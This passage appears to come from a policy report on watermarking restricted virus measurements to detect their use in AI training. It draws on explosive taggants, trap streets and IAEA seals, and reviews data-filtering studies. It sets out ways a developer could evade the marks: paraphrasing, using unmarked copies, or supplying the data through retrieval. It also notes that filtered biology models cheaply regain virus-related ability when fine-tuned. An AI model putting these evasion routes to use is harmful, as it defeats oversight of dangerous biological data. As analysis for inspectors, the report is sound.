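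Chance alone is unlikely to produce such a large difference, but taggants may not be the main cause. Tagged explosives come from licensed sellers who keep records, and a theft from a locked store gives the police other leads. Many of the remaining bombings used gunpowder or fireworks against mailboxes and telephone booths, and such attacks are probably harder to solve. Forensic specialists also ask to attend large bombings, so they may look for taggants most carefully in the cases that would get the most attention anyway.

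Switzerland introduced licences and secure storage along with taggants, and the number of explosives retailers fell from 200–300 to fewer than 50. Bombings later declined, but the National Research Council reports that political changes in the region were part of the reason. The Swiss police found taggants useful for identifying stolen explosives and linking bombings by the same person.

Gaps in coverage can last for years. The National Research Council's table lists dynamite 31 times between 1989 and 1994, and in 21 of these cases it was untagged, although tagging had been required for at least nine years. Some of this dynamite may have been old stock. Some may have been tagged, because the laboratory concludes that an explosive was untagged if it finds fewer than ten taggant particles, and its staff considered the usual amount of taggant barely enough for reliable recovery.

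Taggants don't help with home-made explosives. The Irish Republican Army made large bombs from farm fertiliser, which it could get from sympathetic farmers. British officials therefore saw little reason to pay for taggants, and they believed their controls on commercial explosives had driven the group to make its own. A company can likewise avoid the institute's marks by training on public virus data or paying another laboratory to repeat the measurements. Repeating the measurements would be expensive, and controls that forced a company to do so would at least have slowed it down.

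### Trap streets and invented listings

A trap street is a fake street that a mapmaker adds to a map to catch people who copy it. A rival who surveys the area won't find the street, so a rival map that shows it was probably copied. Publishers of directories and dictionaries add invented people and words for the same reason.

In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Feist Publications, Inc. v. Rural Telephone Service Co.* (1991), a trap had exposed copying. Rural, a telephone company in Kansas, published a directory with about 7,700 listings. Feist wanted to publish a larger directory covering 11 telephone areas and offered to pay each company for its listings. Only Rural refused, so Feist used its listings without permission.

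Feist picked out 4,935 of Rural's listings and hired people to check them and add street addresses. Even so, 1,309 of the 46,878 listings in Feist's finished directory were identical to Rural's, including four that Rural had invented as traps and the checkers had missed.

Rural won in two lower courts, but the Supreme Court ruled for Feist. Copyright protects only what an author creates, and someone who finds a fact hasn't created it. The Court rejected the "sweat of the brow" theory, under which some earlier courts had protected directories as a reward for the work of compiling them. A compiler can still have copyright in an original selection or arrangement of facts, but Rural had only listed its customers alphabetically.

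The institute would face the same problem if it relied on American copyright law, because its measurements are facts. Even if a watermark proved that the company used the institute's files, the company could still win. The institute would need a different legal basis, such as the agreement its recipients signed. A company that got the file from someone else never signed that agreement, so the institute would have to find out which recipient broke it or show that the company violated some other law.

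Invented facts such as Heritage Pie work much like Rural's false listings, but a trained model is harder to check than a directory. Anyone could look up the four false names in Feist's book, and each had to appear only once, whereas a model has to train on many passages about the pie before a test can detect that it learned the invented fact.

An invented place can become real, which weakens it as evidence of copying. In the 1930s, mapmakers added an invented town called Agloe to a map of New York State. According to the usual account, someone later saw the name on a map and opened the Agloe General Store there. When the town appeared on a rival's map, the rival could point to the shop as evidence that Agloe existed. A secret random string avoids this problem because nobody would use it as a name.

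### The Ordnance Survey case

People often cite a British map dispute as a success for trap streets. In 2001, the Automobile Association (AA) and its owner, Centrica, settled a copyright claim by Ordnance Survey, Britain's national mapping agency. Centrica agreed to pay £20 million over two years and accepted that the AA had used Ordnance Survey maps to make its own, according to Estates Gazette's *AA map copyright dispute settled*. The claim covered more than 500 publications, with over 300 million printed copies.

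The evidence Ordnance Survey described was stylistic. Osborne Clarke's *AA loses way in map dispute* reports that Ordnance Survey compared the maps in detail and said the AA had copied features such as the width of roads. The New Law Journal refers to unique "fingerprints" that experts found in the AA's atlases. According to the Archaeology Data Service, Ordnance Survey also looks for its own errors in other people's maps, but this doesn't mean that it planted those errors or that they decided the case.

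Road widths are like a mark because a mapmaker can choose them fairly freely. But Ordnance Survey didn't choose them at random to test for copying, so nobody could calculate how often an independent mapmaker would choose the same ones. Many matching features together can still be convincing evidence of copying, but the parties settled, so no court decided how convincing these were.

### Seals on nuclear material

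The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't secretly use civilian nuclear material for weapons. Measuring uranium or plutonium is too slow for inspectors to repeat for every container on every visit, so they measure the contents once, seal the container and record the seal's number. If neither the seal nor the container shows signs of tampering at the next visit, they can rely on the earlier measurement. The IAEA calls this preserving continuity of knowledge.

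The traditional IAEA seal is a small metal cap that closes over the ends of a wire. Before using a seal, staff record a unique pattern of scratches inside it. An inspector later removes the seal and sends it to IAEA headquarters in Vienna, where staff compare the scratches with the record. The pattern acts like a random key. It is very hard to reproduce in metal, whereas anyone who has a digital mark can copy it perfectly.

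A broken seal means inspectors can no longer rely on the old measurement, but it doesn't prove theft, because a worker may have damaged it by accident. Inspectors ask for an explanation, look at any camera footage, and count or measure the contents again. If everything is there, they attach a new seal.

North Korea openly broke seals at its Yongbyon nuclear site in December 2002, shortly before it expelled the inspectors, and Iran removed seals at its Natanz enrichment plant in January 2006 while inspectors watched. The seals couldn't stop either country, but they made it harder to restart the work unnoticed.

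A hash is the closest equivalent for data. An inspector could record the hash of a company's training corpus and check months later that nobody had changed a file. This would help if the company had promised to train only on that corpus and the inspector wanted to examine it later. But the hash couldn't show whether someone had copied the corpus, because copying leaves the original unchanged. Taking uranium out of a drum, by contrast, makes the drum lighter, so weighing it again will reveal the loss.

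### Iraq and undeclared material

Inspectors can seal only the containers they know about. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq had declared a stock of nuclear material, most of it at the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad. The IAEA regularly inspected the declared sites and found the material where it should be.

After the war, the United Nations Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they uncovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium for weapons. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings that the earlier inspections hadn't covered. In June 1991, inspectors photographed trucks carrying away huge magnets from the enrichment equipment. The earlier checks on the declared uranium had been accurate, but they hadn't included the undeclared material in the secret programme.

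In 1997, the IAEA's governing board approved the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that gives inspectors more information and access. More than 140 countries have brought such an agreement into force. These countries must report activities that may involve no nuclear material, such as making parts for enrichment centrifuges. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces to collect dust. Enrichment tends to release tiny uranium particles, which a laboratory can analyze to tell whether someone has enriched uranium beyond the declared level.

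An inspector of AI companies could borrow much of this approach, for example by asking for records of data purchases and large training runs and by visiting data centres that the company hadn't mentioned. The dust samples are harder to imitate. Enrichment changes uranium in a way that a laboratory can measure, so uranium particles reveal it even if nobody marked the uranium. Training on an unmarked copy of the institute's notes also changes a model's weights, but no laboratory can reliably tell that change from the effect of similar public text.

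## Why a negative test does not show that knowledge is absent

Suppose the institute tests the company's model and finds no trace of its mark. The company then claims that the model can't know what is in the institute's measurements. This claim depends on three steps:

1. The test found no trace of the mark, so the company didn't train the model on marked copies.
2. The company didn't use marked copies, so it didn't use the data at all.
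3. The company didn't use the data, so the model doesn't have the knowledge.

Each step can fail, and there are six ways in which that can happen.

| Step | What may have happened instead |
|---|---|
| No marked copies | The company used marked copies, but the trace is too weak to detect |
| | The company used marked copies, but the mark was lost |
| No use of the data | The company used unmarked copies |
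| No knowledge | The model learned the same facts from other texts |
| | The model inferred the facts from permitted material |
| | Documents or tools supplied the facts after training |

Only the first two involve marked copies, so even a perfect test, which would flag every model trained on a marked copy and no others, would not rule out the other four.

### From the test to the training data

In the benchmark test by Sander and colleagues, the null hypothesis is that the watermark had no influence on the model's predictions. This is true both of a model that never trained on the benchmark and of one that trained on the original questions before anyone rephrased them, so a negative result does not show which of the two was tested.

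A high p-value doesn't settle the matter either, because a model with a faint trace can easily produce one too.

If the institute knows the test's power, the company could reasonably argue that a powerful test would have found a trace. But the power depends on how the company trained its model. By the earlier estimates, a test that works well after 16 passes through the notes will usually fail after one. The institute should therefore report a negative result together with the kind of training the test would have detected, such as "at least eight passes through the notes".

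If the mark was lost before or during training, the institute can't make up for the loss by scoring more text. Paraphrasing can remove the mark and differential privacy can suppress it, but the model could still answer questions about viruses without it.

The second step fails if unmarked copies exist, and the institute may have made some itself. Its instruments produced raw files before anyone could mark them. A researcher may have emailed an early version to a co-author, or a journal may have published a table as a supplement. If the institute started marking in 2026, every copy it shared in 2025 is unmarked, and a company that knows this can look for an older version.

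### An example with invented numbers

All the numbers in this example are invented. An inspector thinks there is a 20% chance that a company trained its model on the institute's data. Sixty percent of the copies in circulation are marked, and the company is equally likely to have got any copy, marked or unmarked. The test has a power of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. Every model trained on the data has the knowledge, and so do 30% of the others, which got it elsewhere. The table shows the average results for 10,000 models in this situation.

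| | Models | Negative results | Negative results from models with the knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on marked copies | 1,200 | 120 | 120 |
| Trained on unmarked copies | 800 | 792 | 792 |
| Not trained on the data | 8,000 | 7,920 | 2,376 |
| Total | 10,000 | 8,832 | 3,288 |

Of the 8,832 models with a negative result, 912 trained on the data, so a negative result lowers the chance that a model trained on the data from 20% to about 10%. The chance that the model has the knowledge falls less, from 44% to about 37% (3,288 of 8,832), because many models that never trained on the data also have the knowledge.

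Even a test with 100% power would barely change this. It would lower the chance of use to 9.1% and the chance of knowledge to 36.4%. Marking every copy would help more, lowering those chances to 2.5% and 31.7% even with a power of 90%. But the chance of knowledge can't fall below 30%, however good the marks and the test are, because 30% of models that never trained on the data have the knowledge anyway.

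The example also assumes that the company picks its copy at random. If a company that wants the data finds an unmarked copy nine times out of ten, a negative result lowers the chance that it used the data from 20% to only 18.5%.

### What models can do without the data

The 30% in the example is a guess, but researchers have begun to measure how much a model can do in a field when its developers have left out the relevant data.

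Evo 2 did poorly on virus-related tasks after its developers left viruses that infect eukaryotes out of its training data. Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025) gives ethical and safety risks as the reason.

Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, measured the loss of a 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2. A model that guesses at random among the four DNA letters has a perplexity of 4. Evo 2's median perplexity on human-infecting viruses was 3.83, so it did little better than guessing. The researchers had to shorten the stretch of DNA that the model could read at once, which may partly explain this result.

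They then trained the model further on genomes of human-infecting viruses and tested it on 12 others they had held back. The median fell to 3.55. A control version, trained further on viruses that infect bacteria, reached 3.73, which was not a statistically significant difference. The retrained model could also predict some effects of mutations in a virus that neither Evo 2 nor this further training had included. Its AUC was 0.59, while the original and control versions did no better than chance, but a specialised tool reached 0.8, so the reversal was only partial.

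Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, also found that performance partly recovered on a task where Evo 2 had first scored close to zero. Even before any further training, they could extract useful signals about these viruses from the model's internal representations.

Neither team could compare Evo 2 with an otherwise identical model trained on the excluded viruses from the start. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for protein models with 8 million to 3 billion weights in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They trained models of each size with and without viral proteins, then checked how well each model's ranking of mutations matched laboratory results. Leaving out the viral data lowered the largest model's average correlation with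 those results by 0.124 for viral proteins and hardly changed it for other proteins.

Comparing the smaller and larger models gives a rough estimate of how much of this ability comes from permitted material. Between the smallest and the largest model, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 with viral data in training and by 0.071 without it. The models therefore made about 36% of the improvement (95% confidence interval 13% to 60%) without training on any viral proteins, although the data included some close relatives of them. Further training on the removed proteins restored almost all of the lost performance, and for the largest model this cost about $80 in computing time. It requires having the removed data, which is a reason to control access to data.

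Leaving data out has worked better in language models. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens. For some models, they first removed the 8% to 9% of documents that contained several terms from a list of sensitive biology topics. They then tested the models on related but harmless facts, as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. When the test scored each possible answer separately, the filtered models did no better than chance, and their general abilities didn't suffer. After further training on about 300 million tokens of text on the filtered topics, they still scored below the unfiltered model.

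This is good evidence that filtering can keep knowledge out of a model, but the filter removed nearly everything on the subject. A negative test for the institute's mark shows at best that one source is missing from the training data, and the company may still have trained on every published paper about the same viruses.

*Under the Influence* (2026) reports a narrower experiment, in which researchers removed only the texts that supported particular facts. Small models trained without these texts were only 3.7 percentage points less accurate on the facts in one corpus and 3.2 points less on those in Wikipedia. The models may have learned the facts from passages that the filter missed, inferred them from other facts, or guessed from the options in a multiple-choice test. Accuracy also could not fall far, since even the model trained on all of Wikipedia answered only 13.4% of the full test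 correctly.

### Learning part of a skill from other material

A chess experiment shows more clearly how a model can infer what its developers withheld. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) trained models on written records of chess games. Replies to check were included in the models' input, but the models were never trained to predict them. When several replies were legal, one model's top-ranked legal reply matched the move played 64% of the time, compared with 68% for a fully trained model and 30% by chance.

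The model had learned to judge which replies were good but not that it had to get out of check. It gave about half of its probability to moves that ignored the check, while the fully trained model gave them 2%. Models trained only on games without any checks judged replies nearly as well, so reading the replies was not the main source of this ability. At the first check of a new game, these models ranked the move actually played highest among the legal replies in 65% to 68% of cases, compared with 68% to 71% for fully trained models.

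Marosi and Antal then let the models train on the replies. The most advanced models reached the target level with less than 1% of the tokens a new model needs, or 3.1% to 7.5% including some preparatory training. A scrambled version of the rule, equally hard for a new model, took them 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens as the real one, so they must have already learned something about the real rule.

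A model can score low on a skill that it would need very little training to learn. In one experiment with chemical formulas written as text, a model gave the correct symbol a probability of 0.04%. After only two updates to its weights, the probability was 36%.

There is a formal version of this point in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026). If *D* is the excluded data and *W* the finished weights, complete filtering gives

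*I*(*D*; *W*) = 0

where *I* is the mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The weights then reveal nothing about which excluded examples the developer removed. But the permitted data can still support the same task. Even a perfect test for marks couldn't establish more than this kind of independence from the institute's copies.

Studies disagree on whether larger models recover removed knowledge more easily. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical text token by token and found that filtering became more effective as models grew. In medicine, their largest filtered models performed as if they had been trained with about 7,000 times less computing power. Marosi and Antal also found that the gap widens as a model improves, but that the model then needs less data to close it. In contrast, Maiwald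 and colleagues found that larger protein models needed a bigger share of their original training to recover. The amount of training needed to recover may depend on the kind of data, so the institute can't assume that either result applies to its measurements.

Developers can also keep more knowledge out of a model than filtering alone does. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models on filtered text while repeatedly adjusting the weights to make predictions of medical text worse. To catch up with an unfiltered model, a billion-weight model trained this way needed more than 20 times as many tokens of medical papers as one trained on filtered text alone. If the institute's main worry is what someone could later do with a model, it should check both whether the model has the knowledge now and how easily it can regain it.

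### Facts supplied after training

A model that lacks a fact can still use it when someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models did well on biology questions when given a passage that contained the answer. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes another method that concentrates unwanted knowledge in a few weights, which the developer can delete. The researchers expect this method to have the same weakness.

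The company could therefore keep the institute's notes in a private database and let its model search them. A test of the model's weights would correctly come back negative, because the model was never trained on the notes, but users would still get answers based on the measurements.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that a model adds little in such a case, because a person with the same search tool could look up the information directly. This argument is reasonable for a single fact on a public website but less reassuring for thousands of laboratory records that only the company can search, particularly if the model can combine them faster than a person could.

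### A mark without the knowledge

A positive test does not show that a model has learned much of the content, either. In the benchmark experiment by Sander and colleagues, for example, the test for ARC-Easy gave a p-value of 0.001 when the model's accuracy had risen by only about five percentage points.

In the institute's case, the mark is in the notes and the valuable content is in the measurements. A company might train a model on the notes but not the tables of measurements, and the model would still show the mark. A developer might also train a model on everything and later suppress its knowledge of viruses, which could leave some of the trace in place.

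Suppose that in the invented example only half of the models trained on the data acquire the knowledge. A positive result still raises the chance of use from 20% to 93%, but it raises the chance of knowledge only from 34% to 49%. The result would be strong evidence that the company broke the rules but weak evidence that its model is dangerous.

Questioning the model directly is more informative, but the results can also be wrong. O'Brien and colleagues started from a multiple-choice test on which always picking the longest of four answers scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. They therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. A direct test can also miss knowledge that a model would show with a different prompt or after a little more training.

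### When a negative result is most useful

A negative result is much stronger evidence that a model lacks the knowledge when the data are new and exist nowhere else. Suppose the institute measures a property of a virus that nobody has measured before. It marks every copy before any leaves the building, shares them with three groups instead of forty, and includes enough marked text to give the test a 90% chance of detecting the kinds of training it considers likely. Having fewer recipients also means fewer places where a copy could leak and fewer people who could remove the marks from one.

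Suppose, again with invented numbers, that only 1% of models that never trained on the data have the knowledge. If the chance that a model trained on the data is still 20%, the chance that it has the knowledge is 20.8% before the test and 3.4% after a negative result. Given that drop, an inspector could reasonably decide to look at another company first.

The institute could check the 1% figure by questioning models whose training ended before the measurements existed. Any correct answers would have to come from luck, other sources or inference. Later models may infer more, so the institute would have to repeat the check.

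In this case, a negative result would suggest that the company probably didn't train on the institute's copies in any way the test could detect, and that the model probably hasn't learned the measurements. But it wouldn't rule out some of the other explanations.

| Explanation for a negative result | Status in the most favourable case |
|---|---|
| Trace too weak to detect | Less likely, but a single pass through the notes could still escape detection |
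| Mark lost | Remains, because a company can paraphrase the notes or suppress the mark |
| Unmarked copies | Ruled out if the institute also secured its raw files and backups |
| Same facts in other texts | Ruled out until another laboratory repeats the work or someone publishes the results |
| Facts inferred from permitted material | Remains, and may become more likely as models improve |
| Facts supplied after training | Remains |

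The favourable conditions may not last. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend lifting the restrictions on data about a pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak, so that scientists can share the data quickly. That may well be the right decision, but unmarked copies and quotations would soon appear, and a negative result on a model trained afterwards would be much weaker evidence that the model lacks the knowledge.

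The 90% figure also depends on an assumption about the company's behaviour. The institute can measure the power of its test on models it has trained itself, but not on models from a company that knows about the mark and tries to remove it. A negative result, like an intact seal on one drum of uranium, provides no assurance about material outside the inspector's control.

### What marking contributes

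Marks are more useful for deterring and proving violations than for showing that knowledge is absent. In the first invented example, a company that trains on a randomly chosen copy has about a 54% chance of a positive result. That risk may deter a company that expects to lose its licence or access to data if the institute catches it. The deterrent is weaker for a company confident of finding an unmarked copy.

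A positive test can also prove that a model was trained on marked text, even if the model can't answer any questions about the measurements. Before anyone trains a model on a leaked file, a mark in the file can show whose copy it was.
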